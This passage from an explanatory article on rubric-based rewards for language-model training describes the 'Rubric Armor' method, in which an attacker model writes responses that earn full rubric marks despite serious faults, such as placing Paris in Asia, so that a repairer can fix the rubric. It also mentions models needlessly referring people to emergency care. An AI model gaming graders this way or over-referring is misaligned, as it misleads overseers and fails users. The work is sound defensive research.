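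GRPO can undo this choice when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the responses in a group differ only in whether they give the advice, a 10-point penalty and a 100-point gate produce the same update. Zhu and colleagues leave out the division because it gives too much weight to groups whose rewards hardly differ. Developers who set unequal penalties should also leave it out.

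No training study appears to report how often a model refers people to emergency care needlessly. Rubrics may do little to discourage it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, only 2.6% of the medical rubric criteria concerned needless tests. Six of the 34 HealthBench consensus criteria used in that paper deal with emergency referrals. Researchers could start by reporting results on these six separately for prompts that describe emergencies and prompts that don't, before and after training.

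### Building rubrics against adversarial answers

Developers can look for some of these weaknesses before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (October 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues have one language model attack a rubric and another repair it. The attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name.

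An attack counts only if the judge awards full marks and a separate model confirms that the fault makes the response substantially worse. The repairer then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted if the faulty response now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds, but stops early if several consecutive rounds produce no accepted change.

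The team tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where the better one was already known. Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. On the safety questions, accuracy rose only from 89.9% to 91.6%.

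It mattered that the attacker actually wrote the faulty response. When it only described possible faults, average accuracy was 71.7%, and accuracy on one set of difficult chat questions fell from 74.7% to 69.1%. The paper suggests that repairs based on imagined faults can penalise valid responses, which for a critical item would mean failing them wrongly.

The rubrics also improved training. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 user questions and tested each on five measures, with GPT-4.1 as judge. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival. For the other two models, it beat the best rival by 1.3 and 0.3 points.

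Yang and colleagues give every criterion equal weight and use no gate, so in a rubric with five criteria, a response that fails only the newly added one still earns 80%, even if the fault is dangerous. They also search only for responses that get full marks, so they would never find Response A, which fails the most important item and still scores 75%. To test a critical-failure rule, the attacker should search for any harmful response that passes and, separately, for good responses that fail.
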